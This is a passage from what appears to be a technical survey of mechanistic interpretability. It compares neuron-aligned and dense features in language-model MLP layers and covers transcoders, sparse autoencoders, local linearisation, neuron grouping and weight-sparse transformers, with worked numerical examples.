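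Neuron features cannot explain this average, because they make up only about 9 per cent of the dictionary. Even if their neurons were always active, the other features would still average about 59 per cent. The true baseline is probably higher than 1 per cent, since some neurons are active on many tokens and would often be active at the same time as any feature. Still, the average is what we would expect if many of the directions consisted of a few important neurons and a lot of noise.

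Training can also push features towards such combinations with little loss in reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski added a reward for features that four neurons can approximate. After that, 67 per cent of the features had an encoder and a decoder that both matched a single neuron above 0.6, while the unexplained share of the layer's output rose by 1.8 percentage points. Much of the spread in an ordinary transcoder is therefore unnecessary for reconstructing the layer. The spread may still be real, because a dictionary can sometimes imitate a dense mechanism with sparse parts.

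### Setting the counts side by side

The 2023 and 2026 studies measured different things, so their results (92 per cent dense in 2023, mostly single neurons in 2026) don't establish a reversal.

| | Count of 2023 | Count of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One layer with 2,048 plain GELU neurons | Many layers with gated neurons |
| Dictionary | SAE on the neuron activations | Transcoders from the layer's input to its output |
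| What has to match a neuron | Decoder | Encoder and decoder |
| Space of the comparison | Neuron activations | Residual stream |
| Cut-off for one neuron | 0.35 of the squared length, with the next nine below 0.1 | Cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7 |
| Weighting | Each feature counts once | Each feature counts once, or once per activation |
| Separate class for about ten neurons | Yes | No |

The two rules' cut-offs for a single neuron are closer than they look, because a neuron with 0.35 of a direction's squared length has a cosine similarity of √0.35, or about 0.59, with it. Nanda's rule also limits the next nine neurons, while the 2026 rule adds a condition on the encoder. Encoders and decoders often differed considerably in Nanda's SAE, so adding the encoder condition would probably have lowered his figure of 3.9 per cent.

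When each feature counts once, the results are similar. Nanda found 3.9 per cent of features on one neuron, and neuron features make up 5.9 per cent of the dictionary in the Gemma 3 1B transcoder and 4.5 per cent in the Qwen 3 1.7B transcoder. The higher shares come mainly from models with more neurons or dictionaries with fewer features. Most of the apparent reversal is due to counting activations instead of features. Nanda did not publish the share of activations, so his single-neuron features may also have accounted for much more than 3.9 per cent of them.

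Layer depth is another difference. Nanda's model has only one MLP layer, which has to do the work of both an early and a late layer. The transcoder results show how much early and late layers can differ, so a one-layer model is a poor guide to the later layers of a large one.

Nanda could not say how much of the density was noise. The transcoder study provides good evidence that, in some dictionaries, much of the density comes from training. But it puts everything that isn't a neuron feature into one class, whether the feature uses four neurons or four thousand. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they have not quantified features that are nearly neurons, and they don't characterise diffuse combinations. As a result, there is still no count of how many stable features in a large model lie on about ten neurons.

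### Whether neurons are as readable as learned features

Some studies compare how well people or language models can interpret neurons and learned features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applies tests developed for SAEs to neurons. The "key-value memories" in the title are MLP layers, where each neuron's input weights are viewed as a key that the input may match, and its output vector as the value stored under that key. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski's summary, neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks if activations below a threshold are ignored.

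This seems to contradict Bricken and colleagues, who found neurons far harder to interpret than features. One of them rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. On a scale up to 14, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. But the rater saw examples from the whole range of activations, because a neuron with several meanings can look simple in its strongest examples.

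Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether this choice matters. They gave a language model ten text excerpts for one unit and ten for another, and asked it which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts were the ones that activated each unit most strongly, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations. A neuron may therefore have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. Thresholding removes the weak activations, which would carry most of the signal of a feature spread over hundreds of neurons, so good scores for thresholded neurons don't rule out such features.

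Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, made a similar comparison for image models, with 481 participants and 16,835 responses. They selected 80 neurons from each of two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For comparison, they built a dictionary with non-negative matrix factorization, which represents each layer's activations as sums of directions with no negative weights.

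In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron or a dictionary direction, next to nine images for contrast. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. The choice is easy if the first nine clearly have something in common. The researchers also controlled for a semantic confound they had identified in earlier versions of this test.

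Participants did better with dictionary directions than with neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The images came from the strongest activations, so the thresholding that helps neurons in language models did not close the gap here.

This study also measured the density of each direction, using Hoyer's score for how concentrated it is on the neuron axes. ResNet50's directions were more spread out than VGG16's. Participants found ResNet50 more interpretable when they judged dictionary directions, though differences between the networks did not show when they judged neurons. A network can therefore spread its features over more neurons than another and still have features that people recognise more easily.

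The result does not transfer directly to language models. Directions without negative weights cannot represent a feature like the one for Arabic script, whose three largest weights are negative. Hoyer's score also depends strongly on the many small weights in a direction, so a low average could come from hundreds of equal contributions or from ten large ones and many small ones. The trend with depth also differs. In most of the language models, neuron features become more common in later layers, whereas in the image models, dictionary directions had their greatest advantage over neurons in those layers.

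## Ways to explain a neuron-dense feature

The most direct way to explain a feature spread over hundreds of neurons is to work out what each neuron does. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on factual recall in *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts. They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, to study how the model gets from the name to the sport.

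They chose facts because they expected the model to compress them heavily. There are always more facts to learn, and the model never has to recall two athletes' sports at the same position in the text, so these facts can share neurons without interfering. The step from name to sport also has to be nonlinear, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" determines the sport alone.

### Neuron by neuron: the athletes' sports

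The Google DeepMind team first removed the parts of the model that the task did not need. For two-token names, the first two attention layers bring the first name to the surname's position and add the two together. MLP layers 2 to 6 then process the sum, and a linear classifier can read the sport from the result. This reduced model was right for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes, so the explanation had to lie in those five layers.

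The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each detect certain combinations of first name and surname, like the "hot dog" neuron described earlier, and each write out everything the model has stored about the athlete. This would be a code of overlapping neuron groups, and it makes three testable predictions.

If every neuron reads the raw name, the five layers should work in parallel. The researchers ablated the connection from each MLP layer to each later one, leaving its other effects in place. Performance fell considerably, especially for connections from layer 2, so later layers were using something that earlier ones had computed. (A weaker reading is possible, in which layer 2 only rescales the names and later layers depend on that scale.)

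If this explanation is right, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about one person. The researchers found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could complete, ablated the neurons one at a time, and compared the effects across facts. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year he entered the professional league and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

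The third prediction was that neurons with a direct effect on the answer combine the two names themselves. To test this, the researchers measured what they call the non-linear excess. If E is a neuron's average value for each type of name, the excess is

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither)

A neuron that adds up evidence from the two names has an excess of 0. One that computes "and" has 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and one that computes "or" has 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Comparing the excess before and after a neuron's GELU shows how much of the combining happens in that neuron. The median share was about 23 per cent, so most of the combining had already happened in earlier layers.

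Their other hypothesis was "hash and lookup", which starts from a problem with adding names. Suppose a basketball neuron gives each first name and each surname a score and adds them. Then

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If both real players' names push the neuron above its threshold, at least one of the invented names must do so too. The early layers could avoid this by turning each full name into a vector nearly unrelated to those of other names, much as a hash function scrambles its input. Later layers could then look up the sport for each scrambled name.

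The strict version of this hypothesis failed as well. Scrambling should hide the sport until the lookup begins, but a linear probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which a general-purpose scrambler would not do. The researchers did find partial scrambling, with the MLP outputs going 60 to 70 per cent of the way to breaking the equation above completely. A mixture of scrambling and lookup fits these results, but it also fits many others, and the team found it very hard to falsify.

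One neuron was readable, though describing it correctly explains only part of the lookup. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 separates baseball players from other athletes with an AUC of 0.893, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It partly amplifies evidence for baseball that is already in the residual stream, but it still had an AUC of 0.83 with that part of its input removed. In ordinary text, it also fires on some other sports, such as cricket, and on the word "External" in the heading "External Links".

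The team stopped after six to seven person-months. They thought the difficulty came more from the task than from the methods. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict whether George Brett plays baseball, so a network has to store the two facts separately. If the three sports were equally common, even the shortest table for 1,500 athletes would need about 1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,400 bits. Training can fit such a table in many ways, and the intermediate steps don't have to mean anything.

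They recommended treating the early layers as a black box that turns a name of several tokens into one vector, from which later layers can read the person's attributes. They did not claim to have shown that the early layers are uninterpretable. Memorised facts are also close to the worst case for interpreting neurons individually. In the agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues, where a grammatical rule connects many sentences, many individual neurons had recognisable roles.

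### Replacing the layer by its input-output behaviour

Treating a layer as a black box is less of a surrender if one can describe in detail what the box does. A transcoder offers such a description. Dunefsky and colleagues train it to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and λ sets how strongly training favours few active features. The neurons' activations appear nowhere in this objective. If 300 neurons jointly turn one input pattern into one output pattern, a transcoder can represent the whole transformation by one feature with a single threshold.

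The gain is clearest when one traces a feature through several layers. One SAE feature affects another across an MLP through every neuron in between, and each neuron's slope depends on the rest of the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that seems to activate a later feature on one sentence. One cannot tell from that sentence alone whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether the Polish feature can be present without activating it.

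With transcoders, feature i in one layer makes a direct contribution to the input of feature j in a later layer of

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product of the decoder and encoder directions is fixed once training ends, so only the strength fᵢ depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.5, feature i contributes 1.5 to feature j wherever fᵢ is 3, and nothing wherever feature i is inactive. We therefore don't need to run the model on any text to list everything that could directly activate feature j.

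The same method works with the model's vocabulary. Taking the dot product of a feature's encoder with each token's embedding shows which tokens would activate the feature most directly. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from Pythia 410M without knowing which were which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to mean much in samples of this size.

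These explanations leave out the neurons. We can know that a feature detects Polish surnames without knowing which neurons detect them, how their thresholds combine, or what would happen if one were removed. But we may not need to know this to explain what the layer contributes to an answer. The rest of the model receives only the layer's output, not the individual activations, so a correct account of the layer's inputs and outputs may be enough.

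The reply depends on the account being correct, and training checks that only on the text it uses. Suppose two neurons together compute

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2)

The layer's output rises with x up to 2 and then stays at 2. If x never exceeds 2 in the training text, a transcoder with the single feature ReLU(x) reproduces the layer perfectly. But at x = 5, the layer outputs 2 and the transcoder outputs 5. The neuron that the transcoder leaves out had no visible effect in training, but it determines the layer's output on unusual inputs, and a researcher may want to predict the layer's behavior on exactly those inputs.

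Such mismatches seem to occur in practice. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test, the transcoder features without a matching neuron contributed little to the match with the layer's Jacobian. A transcoder can also reconstruct the layer's output well and still change the model's behaviour. Their own transcoder with 64 active features left 16.6 per cent of the output unexplained, and the smaller Gemma Scope one left 15.6 per cent. But the change in the model's next-token predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, was 0.77 for theirs and 4.59 for Gemma Scope's. The two reconstruction figures refer to slightly different targets, though that is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference in KL.

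Cross-layer transcoders move further from the original mechanism because one feature can write to several later layers at once. In two such transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features unlike any neuron generally put more than 80 per cent of their decoder's squared length into later layers. Such a feature can directly produce a result that the model reaches through several intermediate MLPs, so the resulting graph is shorter but may omit steps.

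### Linearising around one input

Another strategy keeps the real neurons and gives up on covering all inputs at once. Take one input x₀ and one quantity y to explain, such as a feature's strength before its threshold. Let rᵢ be the weight with which y reads neuron i. For an SAE feature this is the encoder weight, and for an output direction d it is oᵢ · d. Apart from a constant,

y(x) = Σ rᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

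where σ is the nonlinearity. For a small change δ in the input, each neuron's response is its slope at x₀ times the change in its own input, so

y(x₀ + δ) ≈ y(x₀) + g · δ, where g = Σ rᵢ σ′(zᵢ) wᵢ

and zᵢ is neuron i's input at x₀. The vector g has as many entries as the residual stream, however many neurons the sum runs over. It gives the effect of any small change in the input on the feature, and one can compare it with known residual-stream directions, such as those for "this text is French" or "the previous word is *social*". Each neuron's term is also available separately, so one can check whether ten neurons supply most of g or a thousand do.

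A layer with two inputs and three ReLU neurons shows how this works and where it stops working:

| Neuron | Input to the neuron | Value at x₀ = (1, 1) | Readout weight rᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | x₂ − 1.8 | −0.8 | 3 |

Neuron 3 is off, so y(x₀) = 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The other two give g = (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (3, −1). Raising x₁ should therefore increase the feature, and raising x₂ should decrease it. The next table compares this prediction with the true value as x₂ rises by t:

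| t | True y | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |

The prediction is exact until t = 0.5, when neuron 2 turns off. After that the feature rises where the prediction falls, and at t = 0.8 neuron 3 turns on and makes it rise faster. For ReLU neurons one can calculate these limits in advance. Moving along a direction u of length 1, neuron i reaches its threshold after a distance of

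−zᵢ / (wᵢ · u)

if this number is positive, and never otherwise. The account is exact up to the smallest of these distances.

In a large layer that smallest distance is tiny, but the approximation can stay accurate well beyond it. If the inputs of 1,000 neurons vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, pushing each input up by 0.1 moves about 40 of the neurons across their thresholds. Because each of the 40 has barely crossed, the sum stays close to the linear prediction, as in the population arithmetic above. Linearising therefore suits features spread weakly over many neurons better than it suits a single neuron, where one crossing is enough to make the approximation fail.

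The vector g may not carry over to a different text, where the neurons' inputs change by much more. Suppose each ReLU neuron is active on a share p of inputs, independently from one text to the next, and the neurons' weights are unrelated. The cosine similarity between the two texts' g vectors is then about p, so it would be only about 0.1 if a tenth of the neurons were active on each text. In a real layer, texts that share a feature should also share some active neurons, which would raise the similarity. To measure the similarity directly, one can compute g on a few hundred inputs that contain the feature. If the vectors point in similar directions, their average is a usable explanation for the whole group. If they fall into several clusters, the layer probably detects the feature in several ways.

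There is a second way to linearise, which answers a slightly different question. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) writes an MLP's activations as the neurons' inputs multiplied by a modifier, which is the activation divided by the input:

aᵢ = mᵢ zᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(zᵢ) / zᵢ

Holding the modifiers fixed splits the feature's actual value exactly among the parts of the input, whereas the slopes describe how that value would change if the input changed. RelP, the method Arora and colleagues used to rank neurons, freezes the nonlinearities in this way. The modifiers and slopes agree for ReLU, but they can have opposite signs for GELU. At zᵢ = 1, the modifier is 0.84 and the slope is 1.08. At zᵢ = −1, the modifier is 0.16 but the slope is −0.08, because GELU is slightly decreasing there. We know the modifiers only after running the model on that input, so this explanation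 is as local as the one based on slopes.

Both versions take each neuron's state as given, so they don't explain why the neuron is in that state. This matters most for features that combine conditions. For example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "and" on inputs of 0 or 1. At (0, 0) both slopes are 0, as if neither input affected the feature. At (1, 1) both slopes are 1, which correctly predicts that removing either input turns the neuron off. But they also predict an activation of −1 when both inputs are removed, which is impossible. Recognizing that the neuron computes "and" requires comparing several starting points.

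### Grouping neurons by what they do together

If a feature uses 300 neurons but those neurons fall into a few groups that act together, one could explain the groups. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such groups by semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They record a layer's activations on n tokens as a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

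A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, written as a list of neuron weights that can be positive or negative. Each column of Y gives the strengths of those features on one token, which cannot be negative. For example, suppose one feature has weights (2, −1, 0) on three neurons and another has weights (0, 1, 3). A token with strengths 1 and 2 then has activations (2, 1, 6). Because the strengths cannot be negative, features can only be added, which tends to produce features that make sense separately.

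Unlike an SAE, this method has no encoder. The matrix Y records which tokens each feature was built from, so we can read each feature's examples from it. Shafran and colleagues also make the features sparse by keeping only the largest p per cent of each column's weights and setting the rest to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, keeping 1 per cent would leave 143 neurons per feature, which is still a lot to read one by one.

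They tested the features in two ways, on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small. To test detection, they had a language model describe each feature from its strongest examples, then write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the feature's average similarity to the fitting sentences and its average similarity to the neutral ones. More than three quarters of the features scored above zero. This threshold is easy to pass, since average similarities of 0.21 and 0.20 already give a positive score. The features did about as well as those of large public SAEs and better than those of SAEs with the same number of features and the same training data.

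To test steering, they amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and another model judged whether the text expressed the concept and remained fluent. They made 112 attempts per feature, covering seven strengths and both signs, and counted only the best setting. The factorised features did better than both the SAEs and a method that takes the difference between average activations on labelled examples with and without the concept. This is good evidence that the groups have a causal effect, but it does not show that every neuron in a group is needed, or that the model normally produces the concept through that group.

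Features for the days of the week share a core set of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own that promote or suppress it. Factorising the features a second time merges narrow ones, such as those for JavaScript and Python, into broader ones for programming. A feature like "Tuesday" may therefore look dense partly because it includes a shared "weekday" component, which only has to be explained once.

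The main evaluations used only 100 to 400 features per layer, far fewer than the dictionaries discussed earlier. With so few, the method has to favour broad patterns and may miss rare features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the method is competitive with SAEs in small tests, but that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

Neurons can also belong together because they play the same part in a circuit, even if they rarely fire on the same tokens. Researchers usually sort the units of a circuit into such groups by hand, as Arora and colleagues did with 23 neurons for the Dallas question. *ADAG* (2026) describes a way to automate this. The method gives each neuron two profiles, one for the parts of the input that drive it and one for its effects on the output. To compare two neurons in a given context, it measures how similar their input profiles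 are and how similar their output profiles are, sets any negative similarity to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. It then divides the neurons into groups with spectral clustering, a standard technique.

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 for their inputs and 0.1 for their effects get 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons with the same trigger and opposite effects get 0. This keeps the groups easy to describe, but it can split up a mechanism that works by subtraction. For example, the negative witnesses in the Boolean networks of Adler and colleagues cancel false alarms from the neurons that detect a feature. Their opposite effects would tend to put them in a separate group, and someone would have to notice that the two groups work together.

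Grouping units by their descriptions is riskier still. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) had a language model describe the units in a graph and then group the descriptions. On addition problems such as 114 + 405, the groups had names like "digit tokens" or "numeric context". A judging model classified only 12 of the 1,885 groups' names as arithmetic mechanisms, although earlier work had found such mechanisms among the individual features. The groups still did well on standard automatic tests of interpretability. A group's label can fit the text that activates its members without explaining anything about the calculation, so a proposed group needs a causal test, such as ablating all its members together and checking the effect against a prediction made beforehand.

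### Training a dictionary towards few neurons

The remaining strategy is to avoid the dense explanation by training something sparser. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried three versions of this on transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

- They started each encoder at a neuron's input direction, as described earlier.
- They gave every neuron 16 features of its own, which may be active only while that "parent" neuron is among the layer's most active. Up to four of them can compete for a place among the transcoder's active features. The purpose is to split a neuron with several meanings into one feature per meaning.
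- They started the encoders at neurons and added the reward for four-neuron approximations mentioned earlier. It subtracts 0.05 × Σ(c_enc + c_dec) from the usual loss, where c_enc and c_dec are the cosine similarities between a feature's two directions and their approximations.

The table compares them with an ordinary transcoder, each with 32 active features. The last two columns use the earlier measure of how often a feature's closest neuron in weights, or at least one of the next three, is among the layer's 128 most active neurons when the feature fires.

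| Transcoder | Output unexplained | KL | Closest neuron active | One of the next three active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 1.29 | 64% | 77% |
| Encoders start at neurons | 20.9% | 1.16 | 66% | 70% |
| Features with a parent neuron | 22.1% | 1.15 | 100% | 66% |
| Reward for four-neuron fits | 21.3% | 1.38 | 71% | 57% |

All three methods reconstruct the layer slightly less well. Starting features at neurons or tying them to parent neurons still brings the model's predictions closer to the original, while rewarding four-neuron fits moves them further away. The losses are small in every case, so one can make a dictionary much easier to relate to neurons while losing a few per cent of the output.

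The last column suggests that training mostly has not found the layer's own sparse structure. The second, third and fourth neurons fired with the feature less often than before, with the share dropping from 77 to 57 per cent. They should have fired with it more often if the reward had led each feature to the four neurons that produce it. Shabalin and Piotrowski think the reward may mainly pull each feature towards its nearest neuron and away from the other three, though they also saw many cases in which the other three had related meanings. The 100 per cent for parent neurons is not evidence either way, because the design guarantees it.

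Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They divided a neuron's activations into clusters according to which feature was active, showed a language model examples from one cluster, and asked it which of two sets of four other neurons went with that cluster. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The model was right 73 per cent of the time for the ordinary transcoder, 66 per cent with the four-neuron reward and 60 per cent with parent neurons. The best result, 76 per cent, came from k-means, a simple clustering method applied to the activations of all the neurons with no preference for sparse combinations. So some of the layer's activity seems to fall into patterns that can be identified from a few neurons, but the training methods designed to bring out these patterns did no better than methods without that aim.

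Results from encoders that start at neurons are the hardest to interpret. With this start, features aligned with neurons accounted for 95 per cent of total activation, up from 65 per cent. But encoders that start in random directions also keep part of their starting direction, so staying near a neuron does not by itself show that the neuron's direction was the right one for the feature. A useful control would start each encoder at one neuron's input direction and reward its decoder for matching a different neuron's output. If these mismatched pairs reduced performance as little as the correct pairs, the alignment would come from the training procedure. If they reduced it much more, the correct pairs would reflect something in the layer.

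### Training the model itself to be sparse

One can also apply the pressure to the language model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains transformers while forcing most weights to zero. A feature on one neuron needs at least one input weight and one output weight, while a feature on 300 neurons needs at least 600 nonzero weights. A limit on the number of nonzero weights therefore penalises spreading a feature over many neurons, whereas weight decay, as calculated earlier, does not.

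The researchers compared these sparse models with dense ones of similar pretraining loss on a set of simple tasks. After they removed everything a task did not need, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in the dense ones. Ablating only the units in such a circuit, a tiny part of the network, severely impaired performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient for the task. Circuits could be more accurate if they were allowed more connections.

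A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. In the sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights had explanations that passed the paper's tests. This was not true of the dense models used for comparison, which included Pythia 70M.

This approach clearly imposes the sparsity. The circuits are real, because they belong to the model that does the task, but that model is different from the dense one. Two networks can reach the same loss in different ways, as the toy networks with small and large codes did, so a compact circuit in the sparse model is only a hypothesis about how a dense model does the same task.

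The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges connecting their representations at each stage. Training requires good predictions even when text passes through a mixture of sparse and dense layers, crossing a bridge at each switch. One can then change a readable feature in the sparse model, carry the change across a bridge, and check whether the dense model responds as the sparse circuit predicts.

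If it does, we have learned what a direction in the dense model means and what it affects. But the bridge may map one unit of the sparse model to a combination of hundreds in the dense one. As with a transcoder, we would still not know how the dense layer's own neurons compute that combination.
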